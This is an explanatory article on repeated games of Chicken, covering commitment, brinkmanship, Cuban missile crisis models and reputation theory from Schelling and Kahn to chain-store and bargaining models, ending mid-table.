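# Repeated games of Chicken: why commitments escalate and signals of resolve lose credibility

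## Chicken, commitment and repetition

Chicken is a game for two players in which each does best by standing firm while the other yields, and both do worst if neither yields. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what other people choose, use it to model standoffs such as those between two nuclear powers in a crisis, a union and an employer on the eve of a strike, or two animals that want the same territory. The name comes from a dare in which two drivers speed towards each other down the middle of a road, and the first to swerve is the "chicken". The simplest theory covers a single encounter, but governments tend to meet again and remember who yielded before.

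### Two drivers and a payoff table

The philosopher Bertrand Russell made the comparison famous in the late 1950s. John Foster Dulles, the American Secretary of State, had said that it was a necessary art to get to the verge of war without going over it, and his critics called the policy brinkmanship. Russell answered that people admire statesmen who play Chicken with the lives of hundreds of millions of others, even though they despise reckless boys for risking their own lives in the same game.

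Herman Kahn, a strategist of nuclear war, was more interested in how to win. In a passage from his book *On Escalation* (1965), reprinted in the Globe and Mail's *Who’s the chicken in Trump’s high-stakes game?*, he describes a "skillful" driver who gets into the car drunk, tosses whisky bottles out of the window and wears very dark glasses. Once the car reaches high speed, he throws out the steering wheel, so the other driver faces a car that nobody can steer.

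The payoffs in the table show why this works. Each cell gives Driver A's payoff first and Driver B's second, in arbitrary units.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. If B goes straight, A loses 1 by swerving and 10 by going straight, so A swerves. If B swerves, A gets 0 by swerving and 1 by going straight, so A goes straight. There are therefore two "pure" equilibria, one in which A goes straight and B swerves, and one in which B goes straight and A swerves. Both swerving is not an equilibrium, because either driver could gain 1 by going straight instead. Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves, and the payoffs in the table don't determine which one they will reach.

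The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each driver chooses at random. Let *p* be the probability that B goes straight. Swerving gives A an average payoff of −*p*. Going straight gives (1 − *p*) − 10*p*, which is 1 − 11*p*. A is willing to randomise only if the two are equal, and −*p* = 1 − 11*p* gives *p* = 0.1. The same calculation applies to B, so each driver goes straight one time in ten. Both swerve in 81 percent of meetings, each wins 9 percent, and they crash in 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1). The average payoff is −0.1 each, slightly worse than the 0 each would get if both swerved.

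In *National Security Strategy*, the political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2014) considers the mixed equilibrium the reasonable prediction for a real crisis, in which neither side knows who will give way. His lecture notes set the payoff from a crash at −5 instead of −10. Each side then escalates with probability 0.2, and 4 percent of crises end in a crash. Halving the damage makes a crash four times as likely because players take more risks when they fear the outcome less.

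A crash risk that seems tolerable in one round of Chicken accumulates over repeated play. If the risk is 1 percent per round and the rounds are independent, the probability of at least one crash is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent, over 20 rounds and just over one half over 69 rounds.

### Throwing out the steering wheel

Kahn's driver, player A, can no longer swerve, which removes a row from the payoff table. B now gets −1 by swerving and −10 by going straight, so B swerves. A gets 1, compared with an expected −0.1 in the mixed equilibrium. A step like this, which removes the option of yielding or lowers its payoff, is called a commitment. A is better off with fewer choices, which runs against most people's instincts about bargaining.

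In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling made the same point with an army that burns the bridge behind it. An enemy who expects the army to run may keep advancing, but once the bridge is gone, the enemy has to consider what the army will do when it can only fight. Schelling's modern case was Chiang Kai-shek, who moved a large part of his best troops to the island of Quemoy, close to the Chinese mainland. They would have been so hard to evacuate under fire that an attack would have forced them to fight and probably forced the United States to help. When both sides dread a collision, Schelling argued, the advantage often goes to whoever leaves the other with the "last clear chance" to avoid it, a phrase he borrowed from accident law.

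Slantchev and Collins, in the textbook chapter *Strategic moves and commitment*, both require that a commitment be observable and irreversible. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a device that will automatically destroy the world if anyone attacks, but it deters nobody because the Soviets have not yet told the Americans about it. An opponent can also deliberately avoid noticing a commitment, which Slantchev compares to screening phone calls from people one would find it rude to hang up on. Even a commitment that everyone can see may not be believed. A president may be unable to sign a treaty that Congress would reject, but a foreign dictator who has never dealt with a legislature may doubt this. Schelling worried most about reversibility. He thought the Soviet leaders would always expect an American government to reconsider at the last moment and find a way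 to give them what his children called "one more chance".

According to Kahn, throwing out the steering wheel works only if the other driver is watching and is not doing the same at that moment. If B has already committed, A is certain to get −10 by committing too. Each player therefore has a reason to commit early, and if both hurry, they may make the crash unavoidable.

A commitment can work even if the other player doubts it. Let *q* be the probability B assigns to A going straight. B's expected payoff is −*q* from swerving and 1 − 11*q* from going straight, so swerving is better when *q* is above 0.1. With these payoffs, B should yield even to a driver who seems only 15 percent likely to hold course. This low threshold makes bluffing attractive and is also why a player's reputation can matter so much.

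Unlike the discarded wheel, the whisky and the dark glasses are meant to make the driver look unfit to calculate. Kahn called such tactics the "rationality of irrationality" in writings collected by the Hudson Institute, the think tank he founded. He did not recommend them to his own government. He wrote that a totalitarian state might get its way by looking insane, but a democracy allied with other democracies could not. Schelling had a similar doubt about using such tactics repeatedly, since a government that must appear responsible in its foreign policy can hardly seem impetuous forever.

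### Brinkmanship

Heads of government can seldom commit themselves irrevocably, as a driver in Chicken can by throwing away the steering wheel. A president who threatens nuclear war over a distant city can still decide not to start one, and the other side knows it. Schelling's solution was brinkmanship, in the strict sense of deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls, so that the other side yields before things get out of hand.

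Slantchev explains the idea with an altered game of chess. In the first version, a disaster worse for both players than losing strikes whenever one player's knight and the other's queen have both crossed the middle of the board. Two rational players will never let this happen. Whoever crosses first wins the point, because the opponent would have to cause the disaster knowingly. In the second version, a referee rolls a die when both pieces are across, and disaster strikes only on a six. If the pieces stay where they are, the referee rolls again after the next move. A rational player may now cross second and stay there. Each roll exposes both players to a one-in-six chance of disaster, four rolls make disaster more likely than not, and the player who can tolerate fewer rolls retreats.

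This contest tests resolve, meaning how much loss or risk a player will bear rather than yield. Players know their own resolve but can only guess at the other's. Slantchev disputes the common claim that the side willing to run the greater risk prevails, because a less resolute player may win by bluffing, at least up to a point, as long as the opponent is unsure.

In Slantchev's worked example, which has its own payoffs, a shared risk adds rather little to an ordinary threat. A challenger makes a demand, and the defender can resist in a way that leads to war with probability *w* if the challenger presses on. Winning is worth 10 to either side and backing down −10. War is worth −15 to the defender and to a weak challenger, but −5 to a tough one. Pressing on brings the weak challenger 10 − 25*w* on average, so the weak challenger backs down only if *w* is above 0.8. The tough one presses on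 regardless. The defender, who gives probability *x* to facing a tough challenger, will accept the risk only if *w* is below 4(1 − *x*)/*x*. At *x* = 0.83 that limit is about 0.82, so the defender would accept a risk of 81 percent, which is enough to deter the weak challenger. The defender will not accept a threat of certain war once *x* exceeds 0.8. The gamble therefore helps only if the defender's estimate falls between 80 and about 83 percent. Slantchev notes that other payoffs would change the width of this range, but the example gives reason to doubt that a little danger can make any threat believable.

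The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the standard historical case. In Slantchev's deliberately crude version, an American air strike would have forced the Soviet Union to choose between war, with a payoff of −10 for each side, and humiliation, with a Soviet payoff of −15. It would have chosen war. Under a naval blockade, the Soviet Union could turn its ships back, for a payoff of −2, or run the blockade, knowing that the United States would then fight. Both governments were equally ready for war in the model, and the blockade succeeded because it gave the Soviet side the last clear chance to avoid one. In *We haven’t got but one more day*, Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) modelled the crisis as a dynamic game of Chicken with brinkmanship on both sides, which they present as an advance on earlier studies.

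### Threats and assurances

To coerce an opponent, a threat to stand firm must come with an assurance, a promise to hold back if the opponent yields. Schelling pointed out that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener also believes that stopping will prevent the shot. On the road the assurance is automatic, because a car that keeps to the middle cannot hit a driver who has left it. Between states the assurance can be harder to believe than the threat.

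How hard it is to commit to a threat depends on its purpose. Schelling distinguished deterrence, which aims to keep an opponent from starting something, from compellence, a word he coined for making an opponent act. A driver who parks across a road to block it is deterring. The oncoming driver must decide whether to collide, and the parked driver can wait indefinitely. To make a parked car move, the oncoming driver has to go so fast that only the parked driver can prevent the crash. Compellence therefore needs a deadline, or the victim can put off complying forever. It also needs a more demanding assurance. A deterrer promises not to shoot if the opponent stays back, and confirms that promise by keeping it each day. But someone who demands a mile of territory has to convince the victim that no demand for a second mile will follow, and Schelling thought that little could show this in advance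 except a long record of keeping one's word.

Threats and promises also burden their senders at different times. Slantchev observes that the sender must carry out a threat or back down if it fails, but must deliver on a promise if it succeeds. A successful promise is therefore tested repeatedly, while a successful threat may never be tested.

Threats and promises also differ in what tempts a player to break them. Suppose A has threatened to go straight whatever happens, and B goes straight anyway. A gets −10 by keeping the threat and −1 by breaking it, so A is tempted to yield. If both have instead promised to swerve, and B keeps the promise, A gets 0 by keeping it and 1 by breaking it, so A is tempted to go straight. Observers doubt the threat because they suspect that A fears the crash, and they doubt the promise because they suspect that A wants the prize. A player known to be timid would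 therefore have no trouble making a promise to swerve credible, but a great deal of trouble making a threat credible. Evidence that threats lose credibility over time therefore does not show that promises of restraint do, or vice versa.

### What repetition adds

In a repeated game, the same players play the same contest, called the stage game, round after round. The 18 percent figure is calculated as if the rounds were independent draws, which leaves out most of what makes repetition interesting.

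Players in a repeated game have a reputation to protect. Slantchev writes that, by ordinary reckoning, it may not be worth a war for the United States to defend Kuwait for the Kuwaitis' sake, or West Berlin for the sake of other Germans. If failing to act would also invite challenges elsewhere, the losses from fighting have to be weighed against those later losses. In the table, going straight against a driver who also goes straight lowers a player's payoff by 9 compared with swerving. Suppose that the player survives the crash and that it convinces every later opponent to swerve. The player then earns 1 a round instead of −0.1, and recovers the 9 in the ninth round after the crash. Slantchev's conditions are that the player cares enough about the future, that the contests go on for a long time, and that a reputation earned in one place carries over to related ones. He considers all of these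 difficult to achieve. A player destroyed in the crash has no later rounds in which to recover the loss.

A foreseeable last round can prevent cooperation from the start. Slantchev illustrates this with a hypothetical exchange in which Israel gives up land and the Palestinians give up violence, both in steps. If every step goes through, each side gets a payoff of 5, but Israel would get 6 by stopping at the final step. The Palestinians, expecting that, would stop one step earlier, and Israel would stop before them. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step, so the process ends at the first move with payoffs of 1 and 0. Slantchev expects real negotiators to complete a few steps, because they are unsure of each other's incentives, and then to falter as the end approaches.

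Repetition also leaves a record of each player's conduct, and the beliefs that other players form from it are that player's reputation. Bayes' rule is the standard account of how they should form those beliefs. It multiplies how likely each explanation seemed beforehand by how likely the new evidence would be if that explanation were true, then compares the results. Suppose a drawer holds five coins, four fair and one with heads on both sides. Someone tosses a coin drawn at random, and it lands heads. In 100 such trials, the two-headed coin would be drawn about 20 times and give 20 heads, while the fair coins would be drawn about 80 times and give about 40. The two-headed coin accounts for 20 of the 60 heads, so the probability that it was drawn rises from one fifth to one third. A second head from the same coin would raise it to one half, and a single tail would reduce it to zero. If all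 five coins are shiny, finding that the drawn coin is shiny would change nothing, because evidence equally likely under every explanation doesn't help distinguish between them.

Formal models of reputation assume that one of the players might be a "commitment type", who always takes the same action whatever the consequences. A player's reputation is the probability that others assign to its being that type. Whether governments, or people in general, reason this way is an empirical question.

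Russell and Kahn both thought that repetition would make Chicken more dangerous, but for different reasons. Russell expected a few contests to end safely, until statesmen came to dread the loss of face more than nuclear war. In the table, this means a larger loss for swerving alone. If that loss rises from 1 to 5, each driver goes straight with probability one sixth, and the chance of a crash over 20 rounds rises from 18 to about 43 percent. If it passes 10, neither driver has any reason to swerve. Kahn, in a passage that a reviewer quoted in The New York Review of Books in July 1965, feared that war might become very likely through Chicken "being played once too often". He thought that after enough safe endings, the danger would look less real than the gains and prestige at stake.

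Neither of them settled what a rival should conclude from the last contest about the next one, and there are five positions on this question. The first holds that a player's conduct reveals a lasting trait, so every retreat should make the next threat less believable. The second holds that credibility can also decline without any retreat, because a long record gradually reveals what kind of player made it. The third holds that observers mostly ignore the record and judge each crisis by the interests and power at stake. The fourth looks at the signal itself, and at what the sender gave up to send it or would lose by going back on it. The fifth sees the main danger in commitments that both sides believe too late or cannot escape, so that the players crash even though neither has lost credibility.

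## The case that each retreat costs credibility

In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling argued that American threats were interdependent. The United States had to react in one place so that Soviet leaders would believe it would react in another. He thought this was why the United States had stayed committed to Berlin. It would be bad if Europeans or Latin Americans saw a withdrawal as cowardice, but he thought the American reputation with Soviet and Chinese leaders mattered most, because deterrence depended on what they expected.

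His extreme case was California, which the United States could not give up and still persuade the Soviet Union that it could not have Oregon, Florida or Maine. If the United States then went to war over Texas, the Soviets "could sue for breach of promise", since they had good reason to think Texas was theirs too. Much of deterrence therefore consists of convincing an adversary that the United States would defend distant places somewhat as it would defend California. It has to defend Pakistan, for example, if failing to do so would lose it Soviet respect for its other commitments, and if both governments know this.

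Schelling did not think a government could cancel such a commitment by announcing that it no longer cared, because a commitment that could be cancelled that way would have been worthless to begin with. The United States had never clearly promised to prevent the Berlin Wall, but some people expected it to act, and its later statements about the limits of its rights in East Berlin did not fully persuade them. When a state gets out of one commitment, he wrote, others stop believing the commitments it still wants to keep. In his most eloquent example, Rome declined to defend its Spanish ally Saguntum against Hannibal, and the Volciani, another people in Spain, later told the Romans to look for allies where nobody had heard of Saguntum. A promise to fight for an ally is a threat to an enemy, so a state that fails to fight can lose credibility with both, but such a failure is not evidence about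 assurances.

### The chain-store paradox

Schelling assumed that Soviet leaders would draw conclusions about one place from American conduct in another. *The Chain Store Paradox*, by the economist Reinhard Selten (1974), describes a game in which fully rational players would not draw such conclusions.

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) models a chain store with a branch in each of several towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop, and the chain then decides whether to tolerate the rival or start a price war. The rival gets 0 for staying out, *b* for entering unopposed and *b* − 1 for entering and meeting a price war, where *b* is between 0 and 1. The chain gets *a*, which is more than 1, if the rival stays out, 0 if it tolerates the rival and −1 if it fights. Each round is a game of Chicken between the rival as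 challenger and the chain as defender, in which the challenger has already committed to not swerving when the defender chooses.

In a single round the defender yields, because 0 is better than −1, and the challenger foresees this and enters. The same happens in every round of a 20-round game, even though it seems sensible for the defender to fight the first few challengers and scare off the rest. In round 20 there is nobody left to scare, so the defender will yield whatever has happened before. A fight in round 19 therefore gains nothing, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round back to round 1, as it did in Slantchev's exchange of land for an end to violence. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out the strange implication that a challenger who had watched the defender fight every previous challenger would still expect it to yield.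 Selten found the clash between this logic and plausible behaviour disturbing, and thought that explaining real decisions would take a theory of limited rationality.

Backward reasoning needs a known last round, and governments rarely know which crisis will be their last. Milgrom and Roberts show that if challengers keep coming forever and the defender is patient enough, a policy of fighting every challenge can keep all of them out. But never fighting is also an equilibrium of that game, as are countless patterns in between, so an endless series of contests makes deterrence possible but gives no reason to expect it.

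### A small doubt restores deterrence

Both papers from 1982 keep the last round but drop the assumption that everyone knows the defender would rather yield. In Kreps and Wilson's model, the defender may enjoy fighting; in Milgrom and Roberts's, it may fight mechanically, whatever the consequences. Either way, the defender may be a commitment type, which never yields, and an ordinary defender can gain by imitating one.

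The amount of doubt needed to deter a challenger depends on the number of rounds left. Let *p* be the probability the challenger assigns to the defender being committed. In the last round an ordinary defender yields, so entering gives the challenger *b* with probability 1 − *p* and *b* − 1 with probability *p*. The expected payoff is *b* − *p*, so the challenger stays out if *p* is above *b*.

With two rounds left, an ordinary defender may fight to deter the last challenger. If *p* is below *b*, however, it cannot fight every time, because the last challenger would then learn nothing from a fight and would enter anyway. In equilibrium, ordinary defenders fight just often enough for a fight to raise the last challenger's belief to *b*, where that challenger is indifferent between entering and staying out. By Bayes' rule, the belief after a fight is *p* divided by the overall probability of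 a fight, so that probability must be *p*/*b*. A challenger stays out whenever the probability of a fight is above *b*, so the first of the two remaining challengers stays out if *p*/*b* is above *b*, which means *p* is above *b*².

With three rounds left, a fight has to raise the belief to *b*², so the probability of a fight is *p*/*b*² and the threshold is *b*³. Each additional round multiplies the threshold by *b*. With *n* rounds left, a doubt greater than *b*ⁿ deters the challenger, who chooses at random if the doubt is exactly *b*ⁿ.

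The table uses *b* = ½. Its last two columns show what happens if challengers think the defender is 10 percent likely to be committed.

| Rounds left | Doubt needed to deter | Chance that an ordinary defender fights a challenge | Challenger's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 100% | stays out |
| 5 | 3.1% | 100% | stays out |
| 4 | 6.3% | 78% | stays out |
| 3 | 12.5% | 33% | enters |
| 2 | 25% | 11% | enters |
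| 1 | 50% | 0% | enters |

With ten rounds left, a suspicion of about one in a thousand that the defender will always fight is enough to deter a challenge. Ordinary defenders bluff less often near the end because a successful bluff protects fewer future rounds, so fighting becomes stronger evidence that the defender is committed. A defender who fights with three rounds left raises the challengers' belief from 10 to 25 percent, because two thirds of ordinary defenders would have yielded.

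One retreat destroys the reputation completely. A committed defender never yields, so a defender who yields must be an ordinary one. Challengers then stop believing that the defender might be committed, Selten's reasoning applies to every remaining round, and in Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium fighting later does not restore the doubt. This is why an ordinary defender fights in the early rounds. Suppose *a* is 2 and someone unexpectedly enters with ten rounds left. By fighting, the defender loses 1 in that round but keeps challengers out for the next six, which earns 12. By yielding, the defender earns 0 in that round and all later ones.

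Kreps and Wilson acknowledge that they chose a model in which a reputation is easily lost, and that this fragility helps make the reputation valuable. If a defender could yield now and then without damaging its reputation, it would have less reason to fight at a loss. The result also requires the defender to be patient. A defender who values the next round at less than 1/(*a* + 1) of the present one, or one third when *a* is 2, yields at the first challenge. Milgrom and Roberts likewise find that a reputation is worth more when its owner can use it sooner and more often.

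A defender who always fights does not have to fight often. Each fight makes challengers think the defender is more likely to be committed to fighting, so the remaining ones soon give up. In one of Milgrom and Roberts's examples, staying out gives every challenger at least three quarters of the payoff from entering unopposed. If challengers initially see about a one in a thousand chance that the defender is committed, at most four will test such a defender, however many rounds there are. If they see a one in a billion chance, the limit is 14.

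### When the evidence is noisy

Taken literally, the 1982 models imply that the United States had no reputation left after the Berlin Wall and that the Soviet Union had none after it withdrew its missiles from Cuba. Real retreats are harder to interpret, partly because most commitments are vague in their details. Opponents exploit the vagueness with what Schelling called salami tactics. A child told to stay out of the water dips in both feet, then stands up, then wades, and no single step seems worth a scolding. When a government lets such a step pass, observers cannot be sure whether it backed down or never regarded the step as a violation. A resolute government may also fail to carry out a threat because of an accident or a change in circumstances.

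Suppose that committed players follow through on 90 percent of their threats and ordinary players on 50 percent. Observers initially give a player a 20 percent chance of being committed. Out of 1,000 such players, 200 are committed and 20 of those retreat, while 800 are ordinary and 400 of those retreat. After one retreat, the probability that a player is committed is therefore 20 out of 420, or about 5 percent. After a second retreat, it is about 1 percent.

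Carrying out a threat raises the probability only from 20 to 31 percent, because ordinary players carry out many threats too. After one retreat, the player has to carry out three threats in a row to get back above 20 percent. Announcements don't change the probability if both kinds of player make them equally often. If every government calls its latest warning final, for example, the probability stays at 20 percent.

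But the opponent cares more about what the player will do next than about the player's type. Before any retreat, the chance that the player will carry out the next threat is 58 percent (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5). After one retreat it is 52 percent, and after two it is just over 50 percent. The forecast changes little even though the player's reputation has collapsed, because ordinary players carry out half their threats. A driver with the payoffs in the opening table should swerve whenever the other is more than 10 percent likely to go straight, so that driver should still swerve.

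The forecast changes much more if ordinary players nearly always back down. If they followed through only 5 percent of the time, a single retreat would cut the chance that the next threat is real from 22 to about 7 percent, and the other driver should stop swerving. So people can agree that each retreat reveals something about a player and still disagree about how much it matters. A retreat damages credibility most when only an unusual player would have carried out the threat. If most governments would fight over the issue at stake, a rival learns little from an earlier retreat.

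### Holding out to build a reputation

In the chain-store game, only the defender has a reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson also studied a single challenger who returns in every round and may be a type that never backs off. In the result, which they describe as a game of "chicken", an ordinary player gives in with a small probability each round and otherwise keeps fighting. Fighting lowers a player's payoff now, but giving in forfeits the rest of the game, so the players can be indifferent between the two only if the opponent is very likely to keep fighting as well. In a continuous-time version, one player may give in at the start. If neither does, an ordinary player on either side has an expected payoff of exactly zero from the rest of the contest, because the expected losses from fighting equal the expected gains from winning.

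Such a struggle can arise only if both players expect to play again. If each challenger appears only once, an ordinary challenger has little reason to pretend to be tough and mostly stays out.

Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, applied similar reasoning to bargaining. In their model, each side may be an obstinate type that insists on a fixed demand forever, and ordinary players imitate this type. The two sides then fight a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to concede. The longer a player holds out, the more likely it seems that the player will never give in, because an ordinary player is increasingly likely to have conceded by then.

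In a simple example, each side demands a share *α*, greater than one half, of a prize worth 1. A player who concedes gets 1 − *α*. Both players discount the future at rate *r*, so waiting loses a player *r*(1 − *α*) per unit of time. If the opponent concedes first, the player gets *α* instead, a gain of 2*α* − 1. Ordinary players are willing to keep waiting only if the opponent's rate of concession exactly offsets the loss from delay. That rate is *r*(1 − *α*)/(2*α* − 1).

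Suppose each side demands 60 percent of the prize, and delay reduces its value by 5 percent a month. Each then concedes at a rate of 10 percent a month. If one player starts with a 10 percent chance of being obstinate and the other with 5 percent, the player with the weaker reputation concedes immediately half the time. If that player holds out, observers raise the 5 percent to 10, making the two reputations equal. Both reputations then double about every seven months. After 23 months all ordinary players have conceded, so anyone still holding out must be obstinate. On average, the player who began with the stronger reputation gets 50 percent of the prize's original value and the other gets 40 percent. A reputation for toughness helps, but both would have done better by agreeing on the first day to split the prize 55 to 45. In *Bargaining and reputation*, the delay disappears as the chance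 of an obstinate type goes to zero.

### One reputation on several fronts

Schelling regarded the interdependence of commitments as a source of strength. If retreating from Berlin would ruin American credibility everywhere, the Soviet Union can be confident that the United States will not retreat. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser find in *Reputational Spillovers* (2026) that interdependence can also be a weakness. They extend Abreu and Gul's model to a central player who bargains with two opponents at once, while each opponent watches the other negotiation. The central player is obstinate either in both disputes or in neither.

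Conceding to one opponent then means conceding to both. The first concession proves that the central player is not obstinate, while the remaining opponent still might be, so the central player has no reason to keep holding out. In the model, governments are right to fear that one retreat will lead to others.

Whether the link does any harm depends on who starts with the strongest reputation. If the central player is at least as likely to be obstinate as either opponent, everyone does as well as they would in two separate negotiations. If one opponent has a stronger reputation than both other players, the central player never gains from the link and may lose.

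An example with demands of 60 percent again shows the loss. The strong opponent has a 20 percent chance of being obstinate, the central player 10 percent and the weak opponent 5 percent. The prize is worth 3 in the dispute with the strong opponent and 1 in the other. If the negotiations were separate, the weak opponent would concede to the central player immediately half of the time. Linking them removes that advantage, and the central player concedes to both opponents immediately with a probability of about 29 percent. The central player's expected payoff falls from 1.7 to 1.6, and the weak opponent's rises from 0.40 to about 0.46.

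The reversal happens because the strong opponent can hold out at first. During that time, the central player loses from delay in both disputes but can expect a concession only from the weak opponent. The central player will keep waiting only if the weak opponent concedes four times as fast as in a separate negotiation. Because the weak opponent is expected to concede that fast, it quickly gains a reputation for resolve when it doesn't. The central player's reputation would fall behind, and it can catch up only by sometimes conceding at the start, so that it gains credibility when it does not concede. The larger the stakes in the dispute with the strong opponent, the more the weak one gains.

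Keeping a concession secret does not reliably protect a player's credibility. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser also consider an opponent who learns that the central player has reached an agreement elsewhere, but not who conceded. The agreement alone makes the central player look more flexible and can trigger an immediate concession in the remaining dispute.

### Where the doubt comes from

All these reputations depend on others believing that a truly committed player may exist. If everyone knows that the chain store would rather yield, and everyone knows that everyone knows it, Selten's unravelling argument applies again.

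Milgrom and Roberts give several reasons for doubt. The contest may be part of a larger one in which fighting is worthwhile. The defender may have found a way to bind itself in advance, or may be wrong about how challengers will react. An organisation run by many people with different preferences, such as a firm or a government, need not act like a single calculating player.

They also show that deterrence can work even if both challengers know that the defender would rather yield, as long as the defender is unsure what they know. In their example, the defender loses 0.2 by fighting and gains 1 from an uncontested round. The first challenger knows that the defender would rather yield, and the defender thinks there is a 50% chance that the second does too. If the second doesn't know, fighting the first will deter the second. Fighting therefore brings the defender an average of 0.5 × 1 − 0.2,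 or 0.3, compared with 0 for yielding. The first challenger foresees this and stays out, even when the second also knows that the defender would rather yield.

A more serious difficulty is that theorists can choose which kind of doubt to assume. Kreps and Wilson suspected that an analyst could get almost any result by picking the right small uncertainty, and they wrote that nothing in game theory would help to make the choice. They also had to exclude an equilibrium in which even a strong defender yields because challengers treat a fight as a sign of weakness. Such beliefs did not seem sensible to them. That is probably right for most threats, but it is a judgement about how people interpret aggression and does not follow from the mathematics. *Bargaining and reputation* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2015) provides some laboratory evidence that people imitate obstinate bargainers. However,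 the experimenters had introduced such bargainers themselves, so it remains unclear how often people suspect that an opponent is obstinate outside the laboratory.

Pei (2020), in *Trust and Betrayals*, objects that commitment types face no temptation, and that the modeller assumes their behaviour instead of deriving it from anyone's interests. Pei therefore studies a seller who promises high quality but always has something to gain by cheating, and whose buyers do not know how large the temptation is. A patient seller can still profit from a reputation for being only slightly tempted. In the equilibria that Pei constructs, however, even the least tempted seller sometimes cheats while buyers are still learning. Unlike in the chain-store game, a single lapse therefore proves little, and a seller who has exploited the buyers' trust can rebuild it.

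The seller's promise is an assurance, so Pei's result does not automatically apply to threats. But it does show that a single retreat destroys credibility in the 1982 models because they assume a type of player that never yields. If observers think even the most resolute government would sometimes back down, a retreat lowers its credibility without destroying it.

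## The case that a reputation wears away even without a retreat

A reputation can wear away over time even if it would survive any single lapse. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that an ordinary player often cannot pass for a committed one forever if others see only noisy evidence of its actions. Observers can eventually infer from the accumulated record which kind of player they face, even if they never catch it retreating.

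### A firm and its customers

Their example has one long-lived player and a series of opponents who each play once. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) presents the same payoffs as a game between a firm and its customers. The firm chooses high or low effort, and each customer chooses a customised or a standard product. The firm's payoff is listed first.

| | Customised | Standard |
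|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Low effort** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The firm earns 1 more from low effort than from high effort, whatever the customer buys. A customer prefers the customised product only if high effort is at least 50 percent likely. In a single round, the firm therefore chooses low effort, the customer buys the standard product, and each gets 1. If the firm could commit to high effort, customers would buy the customised product and the firm would get 2.

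Customers cannot see the firm's effort, only something like a review. Suppose that 90 percent of reviews are good after high effort and 50 percent after low effort. If everyone knows that the firm is ordinary, its average payoff is at most 1.75 however patient it is, according to a formula in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*. The firm gains from high effort only if bad reviews have consequences, and it gets bad reviews 10 percent of the time even when its effort is high.

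Suppose customers think there is a small chance that the firm is a commitment type, which always makes a high effort. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved in 1992 that a patient enough ordinary firm then earns an average payoff close to 2 in every equilibrium. The reasoning is simplest when customers can see effort directly. A customer who buys the standard product must have thought high effort no more than 50 percent likely, so seeing high effort at least doubles the probability that the firm is committed. If that probability starts at 1 percent, six doublings raise it to 64 percent, and every later customer buys the customised product. A firm that always makes a high effort therefore sells the standard product to at most six customers.

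This argument assumes that the game continues while opponents learn. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) points out that in many settings the opponents' own choices affect whether the game continues. In Chicken, a player who has to convince six doubters may not survive the encounter with the first.

### Many small lapses

Fudenberg and Levine's result concerns the firm's average payoff, calculated at the start. Cripps and his co-authors studied what customers believe much later, and found that in every equilibrium, customers of an ordinary firm eventually become almost certain that it is ordinary.

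The theorem has three main conditions. First, every review must be possible whatever the firm does, so that no single review proves how hard the firm worked. Second, it must be possible to tell from a long enough run of reviews how hard the firm is working. Third, customers must have one best reply to the committed action, and the two together must not form an equilibrium of the stage game. High effort and the customised product are not an equilibrium, because the firm would gain by slacking.

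The proof is by contradiction. Customers who use Bayes' rule cannot expect their belief to rise or fall on average, and a probability that moves this way must eventually settle. Suppose it settles at 60 percent. Customers then no longer learn anything from reviews, which is possible only if they expect an ordinary firm to work as hard as a committed one. They therefore buy the customised product regardless of the latest review. The firm can work this out, so it has no reason to make an effort, since slacking brings 3 instead of 2 and the next customer will buy the same product anyway. But if an ordinary firm slacks, its reviews differ from those of a committed one, so the belief cannot have settled at 60 percent. The same argument rules out every level above zero.

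Each lapse is tempting because it is hard to detect. Suppose that customers are 60 percent sure that the firm never slacks, and expect an ordinary firm to slack in one period out of 100. A bad review then lowers their belief only to 59.1 percent. Slacking raises the chance of a bad review from 10 to 50 percent, so it lowers the firm's reputation by about 0.4 percentage points on average, while adding 1 to its payoff.

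Many lapses together reveal the firm's type, but this can take a long time. The table shows roughly how many reviews it takes for the belief to fall from 60 to 1 percent if an ordinary firm slacks at a constant rate and customers know that rate.

| Share of periods in which an ordinary firm slacks | Reviews needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 57,000 |
| 5% | 2,400 |
| 20% | 170 |
| 50% | 33 |

In a sequel, *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004), the same three economists showed that the decline has a minimum speed that holds across all equilibria of a given game. They also extended the theorem to a single long-lived opponent whose beliefs the first player cannot observe, so it covers two governments that face each other for decades. But the theorem describes the decline in rounds of play, and two governments may have only a handful of serious crises in a generation, so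 a reputation that takes 170 crises to disappear would last longer than most states.

Under the theorem, an ordinary firm loses its reputation through a series of lapses, none of which customers can identify with certainty. Age alone does not wear a reputation away, since customers on average become more confident that a firm is committed if it never slacks.

A reputation can wear away without any lapse if information about the player's type leaks out. Mailath and Samuelson describe a variant in which customers see every action but also receive a separate signal of the firm's type each period, as a government might receive intelligence about a rival's intentions. Enough of these signals will expose an ordinary firm that has never slacked. The model still guarantees a patient firm a payoff close to 2 if the signals are barely more accurate than a coin toss, but it does not guarantee any benefit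 from reputation if they are right more than about 78 percent of the time.

### Early gains and late losses

The two results are compatible because Fudenberg and Levine fix the customers' initial doubt and then consider a sufficiently patient firm, whereas the later theorem fixes the firm's patience and follows the doubt as it shrinks. The table gives the average payoff a firm can guarantee itself by always working hard, in the simple case where customers see its effort. The two right-hand columns differ in how much the firm values the next period relative to the present one.

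| Probability that the firm is committed | Next period worth 90% | Next period worth 99% |
|---|---|---|
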